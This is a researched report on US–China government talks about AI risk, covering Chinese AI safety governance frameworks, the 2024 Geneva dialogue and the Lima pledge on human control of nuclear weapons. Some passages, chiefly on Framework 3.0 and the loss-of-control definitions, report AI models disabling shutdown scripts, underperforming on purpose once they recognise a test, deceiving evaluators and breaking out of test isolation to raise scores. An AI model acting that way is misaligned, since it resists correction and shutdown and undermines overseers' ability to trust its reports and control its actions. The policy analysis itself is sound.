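# US–China government talks on AI risk and human control of nuclear weapons

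## Misuse and loss of control in Chinese government documents

The US and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, with long gaps between talks. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and in Lima that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026 under President Donald Trump. The public record of these meetings is thin and, on its own, a poor guide to Chinese officials' concerns. Those officials have written more about AI risk in documents meant mainly for domestic regulators and companies.

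Those documents repeatedly discuss two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as a terrorist who gets a chatbot's help in designing a chemical weapon. In a loss of control, an AI system causes harm by acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. For example, a model ordered to shut down might disable the shutdown script so that it can finish its task. The difference matters for diplomacy because two governments can cooperate against criminals without discussing their own most advanced models, but loss of control is a question about those models.

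A readout is a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting. Each side writes its own, so the two can differ in what they mention. Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. AI can be used in this system well before the final decision, for instance in software that filters warning data for a commander.

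### The Chinese words

Chinese government documents use three words for the wrong use of AI: 误用 (*wuyong*, mistaken use), 滥用 (*lanyong*, abuse) and 恶用 (*eyong*, malicious use). Translators render them inconsistently, though this makes little difference. The English text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has "misuse and malicious use" where the Chinese text (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) has 恶用滥用. Elsewhere, *lanyong* is translated as "abuse".

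The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), can be misleading. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, surveyed the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) for CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, and found no established definition for AI in Chinese literature. Li proposed defining it as a system failing to operate according to the goals humans intended, or humans being unable to effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half of this definition would cover a plain malfunction. Li also records an official use of *shikong* for "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might extract it from an AI model, which is a form of misuse. Counting how often *shikong* occurs in a Chinese text therefore proves little without checking what is out of control and who has lost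 control of it.

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is even more ambiguous. Xi used it in two senses in an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. In the side-by-side text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, he calls for AI hardware and software that are 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), in a passage about high-end chips, where the concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. Three paragraphs later, he discusses risk and calls for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". Georgetown University's translation of the official report, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), renders the first phrase as "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could easily think refers to robots.

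"Control" can also mean control by the state. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) say the party fears, among other things, that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". The 2023 initiative also has a trace of this sense. Its Chinese text asks companies that offer AI abroad to accept the host country's legal jurisdiction, a clause missing from the English version.

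### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

China's Foreign Ministry addressed the **Global AI Governance Initiative** of October 2023 to other governments. In the second of its eleven points, the ministry opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs. In the third, it calls for a common fight against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized crime, and for prudence in military AI. In the fourth, it objects to "technological monopolies" and the disruption of supply chains. Human control first appears in the fifth point, where the ministry asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and lists this alongside explainability and accurate data. The accompanying measures are tiered management and tests graded by risk level, and the initiative does not describe a system that resists control.

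**AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024.** TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and AI regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024). It sorts 26 risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. The inherent risks start with opaque algorithms and end with supply chains, which "certain countries" might disrupt through export restrictions. The risks from use start with false or harmful content and its threat to "ideological security", and go on to include cyberattacks, crime, help for amateurs in making weapons, and cognitive warfare. The last is that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

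The countermeasures, like the order of the risks, give more weight to misuse than to loss of control. The drafters want developers to prevent weapons misuse by keeping sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training and tracing what AI systems end up doing. Uncontrollable AI falls under "ethical risks", for which the drafters list two technical measures: filters against discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and infrastructure. Elsewhere they advise users in those sectors to keep AI under human authorization and be ready to return to manual methods, but none of these measures is aimed at a model that copies itself.

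**Xi's remarks to the Politburo.** In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Most of Xi's speech was about self-reliance, industry, data and talent. One paragraph mentioned "unprecedented" risks, without naming any, and called for faster work on laws and ethical standards and for a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, described the themes as familiar but the session as a strong signal of attention from top leaders. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at the session, publicly warned a few months later of losing control to AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official account of the session does not record whether he gave the Politburo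 the same warning.

In September 2025, TC260 published Framework 2.0, which added a principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" and a third category of risk. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this category, "derivative" risks, joins the inherent and applied ones and covers effects on society at large; the revision also introduced five grades of severity. In the state newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, lists among the derivative risks falling demand for labor, strain on electricity and water, emotional dependence on chatbots, and AI that breaks free of human control. TC260 also made the loss-of-control scenario more specific, adding that it could begin with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence.

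This time they also recommended that humans keep final decision-making authority at critical stages, that developers test regularly for a potential loss of control, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. But misuse and loss of control are still not clearly separated. In the passages that Tsinghua CISS reproduces, the plan for building consensus on "loss-of-control AI risks" begins with limits on the use of AI around nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, to prevent misuse.

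In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in July Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time. He said there that AI should "always remain under human control". The Foreign Ministry had used that phrase in 2023, but Xi's use of it at the conference was new.

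Framework 3.0 followed on September 14 and is the most explicit document in the series, although the short official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions no particular danger. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Unexpected model behavior is now the fourth risk listed, under the safety of models themselves, whereas in 2024 loss of control was listed 26th, as speculation about the future. The risk is that models may take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse orders. A boxed note cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, underperformed on purpose once they recognized a test, and broke out of isolation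 into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The TC260 document still treats misuse as a concern. It gives the spread of hacking ability a separate heading, and its principle on loss of control also demands protection against *lanyong* (abuse) and *eyong* (malicious use). The same principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost word for word what Xi asked for in April 2025, but it ties these measures to agents that slip out of control, whereas Xi named no particular risk. An appendix of about nine pages covers managing the risks of agents. The document still calls innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls as a safety risk.

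### Binding duties and guidance

None of the three frameworks is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a standard for judging a company. 华侨网 reprinted the interview in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Sheehan and Singer find that the binding rules, by contrast, have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about data privacy, discrimination and effects on workers. Standards for labeling AI-generated content are also in force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to add more binding law and relied instead on TC260's yearly updates. A revision of cyberspace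 legislation added AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concluded that the revision placed no new obligations on developers and did not directly address misuse for cyberattacks.

Binding Chinese law covers some kinds of misuse, while others, along with loss of control, are addressed only in guidance. Criminal law applies to a person who commits fraud with an AI tool, and binding rules cover content, labels and personal data. But a developer's duty to keep weapons knowledge out of a model, or to make sure the model can be stopped, appears only in guidance.

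Guidance in China can quickly lead to formal standards. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework. Ten days after the second, it invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. It is still unclear what such a law would require of developers on loss of control.

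### Two readings

On one reading, official concern about loss of control is real and has grown. The best evidence is the sequence of frameworks, but other bodies have moved in the same direction. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety tests for AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. An expert commentary on the CAC's website interpreted the new principle of 2025 as being about threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the frameworks are not just for foreign readers, though TC260 also publishes each one in English. They noted that TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and that the first version had already led to standards in China.

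The other reading is that loss of control remains secondary to content control, social stability and development. The binding rules support this, as does the priority TC260 gives to innovation in the first and third frameworks. Even Sheehan and Singer, who see concern growing, think Beijing weighs opportunity above risk "in both rhetoric and practice" and expect content to remain its top concern. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AI as capable as humans could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

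That ranking is older than Framework 3.0, and the case for it is now weaker because TC260 cites cases of models evading shutdown and breaking out of test environments. But those cases can also add to a more familiar fear, that of a rival's technology. The day before the framework appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. His concern applied whether people or the models themselves were directing the technology.

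The two readings are largely compatible, because one rests on what officials write about and the other on what they require companies to do. Officials' writing has clearly changed since 2023, but their requirements for companies have changed much less. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, a speaker said Chinese leaders were considering AI safety, including both misuse and loss of control, but "haven't made up their mind" about it. Framework 3.0 is firmer about the danger, but it is guidance from a technical committee, and the Politburo has published nothing comparable.

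## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI grew out of the summit that Biden and Xi held at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only that they agreed to set up talks on AI, and did not mention risk or safety. The Xinhua item was a two-sentence news flash, so the omission is weak evidence, but it fits what came later, when US officials tried to keep the subject narrow and Chinese officials kept it broad.

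Five months passed before the governments announced a meeting. In April 2024, after meeting Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told reporters that talks on "the risks and safety concerns around advanced AI" would take place within weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*. The State Department's account of the meeting (2024) listed the AI talks with three other Woodside commitments, on counternarcotics, military communication and people-to-people exchanges. The talks were part of a package meant to steady the relationship, so both governments had a reason to hold them whatever they thought of AI risk.

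In a press call on the Friday before the meeting, US officials said they wanted to exchange views on technical risks, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and expected no concrete results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that US technology protection policies were not up for negotiation. The main such policy was export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips and which the US had tightened repeatedly since late 2022. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) reported that the officials also planned to describe American safeguards, including voluntary commitments by leading companies and required safety tests. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a shorter agenda, covering the technological risks of AI and global governance.

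Nuclear weapons were also a possible subject. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When reporters asked whether this would be a priority in Geneva, an official said only that the US expected to discuss "the full range of risks", according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

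### The delegations

The delegations met on May 14, 2024. Two technology officials co-chaired the meeting for the United States: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who managed relations with the United States as head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

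Several analysts think the talks went badly because the two sides sent different kinds of experts. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the US brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a "mismatch" that drifted into politics and trade.

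According to the official lists, the Chinese delegation included officials from the Foreign Ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, whose standards committee published its first AI safety framework four months later. China's AI regulators were therefore represented, though the lists do not show how much their officials knew about advanced models or whether they spoke. The American delegation had officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce administers the export controls, so the Chinese delegates could complain about them directly to the department responsible.

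Neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants. This makes it hard to accept the claim in the Brookings piece that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. US officials had said they would raise the Chinese military's use of AI, but had described advanced systems as the main subject.

### The two readouts

The governments issued no joint statement. On May 15 the National Security Council's spokesperson released the American readout, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and Geopolitechs reproduced it in full with a translation.

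| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | The two sides compared approaches to safety and risk management | The two sides exchanged views on risks and recognized both opportunities and risks |
| Misuse | US concern about misuse, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Global governance | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; no mention of the UN | A global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
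| US technology restrictions | Not mentioned | Protest against US "restrictions and pressure" |
| Development | Benefits for sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Each side's use of AI for economic and social development |
| Further contact | Need for open lines of communication | Renewed commitment to what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

The Chinese protest is harsher in the government's own English. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which is on the Chinese government's website, uses the phrase "restrictions and repression", whereas American reporters quoted the wording in Geopolitechs, "restrictions and pressure".

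The readouts look similar on governance and development, but each government was promoting a different forum. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Beijing wanted a stronger UN role partly to keep American companies and officials from dominating rule-making, and partly to appeal to developing countries without large AI firms. US officials worked mostly through the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, but were also courting developing countries.

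Both governments nevertheless cooperated at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored. Watson's readout uses much the same vocabulary. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the US co-sponsored. Neither resolution was binding, and supporting them did not require either government to change its export policy or military programs.

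### Misuse by whom?

Watson did not explain what misuse she meant or who besides China was responsible for it (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, 2024). The best clue is from the press call, when an official said that China was deploying AI in civilian, military and national security work, often in ways that undermined the security of the US and its allies. He added that the US had "taken targeted actions to address those risks" and would repeat its concerns in Geneva (Radio Free Asia, *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, 2024).

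Terrorists and criminals who misuse AI endanger both countries, so the two governments have a reason to exchange warnings and compare safeguards. If the US accuses the Chinese state of misuse, the remedy is instead for Beijing to restrain its army and security services, or for Washington to deny them the technology, for example through export controls. The American complaint about misuse and the Chinese complaint about restrictions were thus largely part of the same dispute, which had little to do with the dangers that both governments might want to reduce together.

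The word "misuse" in the American readout is therefore not evidence that the delegations discussed misuse by criminals or terrorists, though they may have. China had called for international cooperation against such misuse in its Global AI Governance Initiative seven months earlier, but the Chinese readout does not mention the subject.

### What the readouts can show

The Chinese readout could easily suggest that Beijing cared about export controls and not about loss of control. The evidence that it cared about export controls is good. Chinese officials protested the controls publicly and seem to have been just as firm in private. After meetings in Beijing that August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said the Chinese position on economics and national security had been "consistent in the room" with public statements (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press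 Conference*, 2024).

The Chinese readout's silence on loss of control does not show that officials were unconcerned about it. The readout also omits misuse, which was certainly an official concern. Watson did not mention loss of control either, although her colleagues had announced an emphasis on advanced systems. Readouts are short, and officials write them for particular audiences. Yang's department published on a Chinese platform, where protesting American pressure would show readers that the delegation had stood firm, but discussing loss of control would not.

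Most commentary at the time focused on US–China relations and drew few conclusions about Chinese views of AI. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" and no material outcome. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), the Singapore-based researcher Manoj Harjani argued that both governments had set low expectations but created a useful precedent, and that export controls would remain a source of friction. He suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a topic for later talks. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre, an American expert on military AI, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear".

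Chinese scholars blamed Washington. In *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that American hardliners would not change their attitude but that China still hoped to cooperate. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) examined China's own commitment to reducing AI risk and found a mixed record. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on advanced AI at a British summit in 2023, and its researchers had made progress on technical safety, but doubts remained about its willingness to deal with the risks of its own AI sector.

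### Participants' accounts

More direct evidence came in 2026, when four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). China-US Focus had similarly reported in June 2024 that the Chinese wanted looser technology limits and had proposed joint research. US officials had ruled out both before the meeting.

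Sullivan gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They were also less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, was important. Misalignment and loss of control therefore seemed abstract to them, and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through the Chinese economy.

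Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese are as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claim. He thinks Chinese companies are behind because they lack computing power, not because their government has chosen another path. If he is right, the Chinese may have called the danger academic partly as a bargaining position, since a government that treats a risk as hypothetical can ask for something in return for discussing it. But Sullivan's explanation fits the Chinese documents of that year better. The safety framework of September 2024, which was not written for negotiations with the United States, also gave loss of control little weight.

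Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives a more favorable account of the meeting. He concedes that Geneva produced no significant results, but writes that both sides identified "critical areas of risk" that needed more work. He does not name these areas. He was arguing for new talks, so he had a reason to stress what had gone well. His account is still compatible with that of the four attendees, because delegates can agree on a list of risks while disagreeing about which are urgent.

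The named witnesses are all American, and they spoke long after the meeting. The Chinese delegates' opinion of the American presentation is much less clear. Chinese leaders may have taken the subject more seriously than the delegates did. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had shown real conviction in private that the two countries should cooperate on AI, though their urgency was "considerably lower" than the Americans'.

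### No second round

For a few months a second meeting looked likely. China-US Focus reported that Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said in June 2024 that the United States wanted to continue the dialogue. At his August press conference in Beijing, Sullivan listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects he had discussed there. But when Biden met Xi in Lima in November, he said only that the two countries had brought their experts together, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

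Sullivan did not explain the delay in August or in his later essay, so the reasons have to be inferred. Export controls are the most likely obstacle. The Chinese wanted them eased, and Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would relax controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. The Chinese also felt less urgency than the Americans. Sullivan believes Xi and Wang saw the talks as a long-term process, and with an American election due in November, Chinese officials had little reason to hurry.

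Two other causes are possible, but the evidence for them is weaker. Sullivan says the presidents' Lima statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Those negotiations may have taken up much of the effort available for AI diplomacy. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts at such talks either turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

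Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, direct US–China engagement on AI safety stayed frozen for two years after Geneva. However, the Lima statement falls within that period.

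## The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024

The most specific point about AI that Biden and Xi agreed on after Geneva was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed itself to this principle in 2022, jointly with Britain and France. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement to a UN committee on behalf of all three, gives the commitment as "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment from the leader who responds to an attack to the officers who report one.

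American officials wanted China and Russia to make a similar promise, and were still asking for one in the weeks before Geneva. China's position was more general. Its 2023 initiative called for prudence in military AI, and that same year China and the US both endorsed a "Call to Action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with a clause on nuclear weapons that closely followed the three-power wording. More than 60 countries endorsed it. They included the United States but not China, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

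On October 24, 2024, about three weeks before Lima, the White House published Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, describes an accompanying framework that let agencies seek waivers from some rules but not from its prohibitions. One prohibition forbids using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The US government therefore already had a stricter rule than the one it would agree on with China, though a later president could revoke the US rule.

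### Wording and negotiation

The presidents met on November 16 and, according to the White House readout, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, but in the one before it the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and in the one after it they stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This last phrase is close to China's usual wording. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes Beijing's own proposals on military AI in almost the same terms. The passage looks like a compromise, with an American sentence on nuclear weapons followed by a Chinese one on military AI.

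The pledge appeared in both sides' accounts, unlike the American complaint about misuse in Geneva, which appeared in only one. Reuters reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the pledge. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, also attributes the pledge to both countries.

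Sullivan explained the agreement to reporters the same day, in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term risk in two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". He called the statement a basic principle to build on, but would not predict further steps and had no assurance that Trump would keep to it.

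Sullivan said little about the negotiations. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he told a reporter who asked whether the Chinese position had moved. When another reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign the Seoul text two months earlier, he replied that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. He later said the talks took more than a year, which suggests they were already under way when China refused to sign the Seoul text.

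China may have accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul Blueprint because of the difference in wording. The Blueprint called for human involvement in everything critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the Lima statement covered only human control over the decision itself. China may also have declined to endorse the Blueprint for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, since the document covered military AI in general and came from a forum outside the UN.

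### What the sentence covers

The decision whether to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process. The process begins when satellites pick up the heat of missile engines and radars track objects in flight. Officers then assess whether the signals are real, who launched the missiles and where they are heading. Staff prepare options, such as waiting, striking a few targets or striking many, and the leader chooses. If the leader chooses to strike, communications systems transmit an authenticated order to submarine, bomber and missile crews, who check it and launch.

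AI could help at each of these stages. It could pick out a faint launch signal, combine satellite and radar data to estimate the size of an attack, or rank the options by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. Such uses are called decision support, in which software gathers, filters or ranks information for a person who then decides. The Lima sentence covers that person's decision. It also rules out a machine that transmits an order no human has given, since the machine would then have made the decision itself. But it does not limit AI in early warning or decision support.

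Suppose the United States adds an AI model to its early-warning system. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach the American mainland from Asia, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. One morning the model mistakes an unfamiliar pattern of sunlight on high clouds for several incoming missiles and assigns high confidence to the warning. The officers on duty know that the model is almost always right, and they spend a few minutes checking the warning on screens that show the same model's output. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. The president in this example joins the call with about that much time left, receives a list of options ranked by another program, and orders a strike before the missiles are expected to land. A human has made the decision, as the Lima statement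 requires, but in response to a false alarm.

Something similar happened in September 1983, without AI, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. His doubts depended on seeing something odd in the data. A model that turned the same data into a single confident estimate might have given him less reason for suspicion.

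The General Assembly resolution describes both parts of this danger: AI could shorten the time for a response, and it could produce "hallucinations" and misleading outputs that lead to accidental nuclear use. Corrupted data could also lead to accidental use. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, worry about the "poisoning" of nuclear decision systems with false information. The three-power formula addresses these dangers better than the Lima sentence because it also requires human involvement in the assessment. But it would not have prevented the strike in the example, because humans were involved at every stage and trusted the machine.

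AI could also improve early warning by correctly identifying the reflection and giving the president more time. India argued that AI could improve nuclear command and control, and Switzerland said it might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A ban on AI at these stages would therefore give up safety benefits as well as military advantages, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed one.

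### Is the pledge worth anything?

The main criticism of the pledge is that neither government gave anything up by making it. The US had already prohibited what the pledge rules out, and Sullivan saw no imminent risk of anyone doing it. Chinese leaders had little reason to do it either, since they want to keep nuclear orders to themselves and are unlikely to delegate them to software. According to the white paper, command of China's nuclear forces is "highly centralized", and units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs.

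Verification is another weakness. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government will let a rival examine the software in its command system, and an inspector who saw the software could not be sure that the same version would be running in a crisis. The leaders also did not define "human control". When Russia opposed the UN resolution in 2025, its delegate argued that without agreed definitions of AI and human control, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had other reasons to vote against the text, but the point applies equally to the Lima statement. For example, it is unclear whether a president who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds controls the decision.

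Supporters can reply that the pledge was never meant to work like an arms control treaty. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had not made such a statement before. Now that it has, Chinese officials would find it harder to defend a system that broke the rule, and American officials have an agreed sentence to start from in later talks. The pledge has also been of some use beyond the two countries, as the UN resolution cited it and urged other countries to make similar declarations. The resolution also cited the British and French commitment, which leaves Russia as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a pledge in the text. India, which is outside the treaty, told the UN in 2025 that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons.

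On balance, the critics are right that the pledge has almost no direct effect. Its value depends on whether the two governments go on to discuss the harder stages, above all early warning.

### An old fear or a new one?

The Lima statement does not by itself show that Beijing fears losing control of advanced AI, because people worried about handing nuclear decisions to machines long before advanced AI existed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The objection to such a system, whether it uses a simple computer or a very capable one, is that it might malfunction or misread events and that nobody could then take the decision back.

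China's white paper on arms control fits this older concern. In it, the Chinese government says that strict regulations and reliable technology prevent any "unauthorized or accidental launch". In a separate section on military AI, it asks for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This could include an AI weapon that acts on its own, but the government does not mention systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down. The idea of AI escaping human control was already familiar in Beijing, since China's domestic AI safety framework had discussed it two months earlier.

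It is not prominent in the UN resolution either, which lists malfunction, hacking, bias and false outputs. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph containing this list, partly because the paragraph seemed to conflate general digital risks with ones specific to AI.

Sullivan presented the Lima statement as a step on both AI safety and nuclear risk. The two overlap because an AI system that escaped human control would be far more dangerous if it had any authority over nuclear weapons. But a government would want human control of nuclear weapons even if it had never thought about losing control of AI, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about advanced AI.

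### Votes and summits since 2023

China's conduct in larger forums is another test of the pledge, but an imperfect one, because the texts considered there cover more than human control of nuclear use.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
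| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, December 2025 | Abstained | Voted against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Voted against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Voted against |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The white paper came out on November 27, 2025, a year after Lima. It has long passages on nuclear policy and military AI, but neither mentions Lima or says that humans must decide on nuclear use. It says the best way to reduce nuclear risk is for other nuclear powers to give up first use, as China says it has. It also says that China is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control" and rapid response, but does not say whether this work involves AI. The Lima statement does not restrict the use of AI in these areas.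 The US considers China's whole account of its nuclear forces misleading. Its delegate told the UN that month that China was engaged in the largest nuclear buildup since the end of the Cold War, "with no end in sight".

Four days after the white paper, the General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution's first paragraph demands human control and oversight of the entire command system, not only of the decision to use the weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) found that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it abstained.

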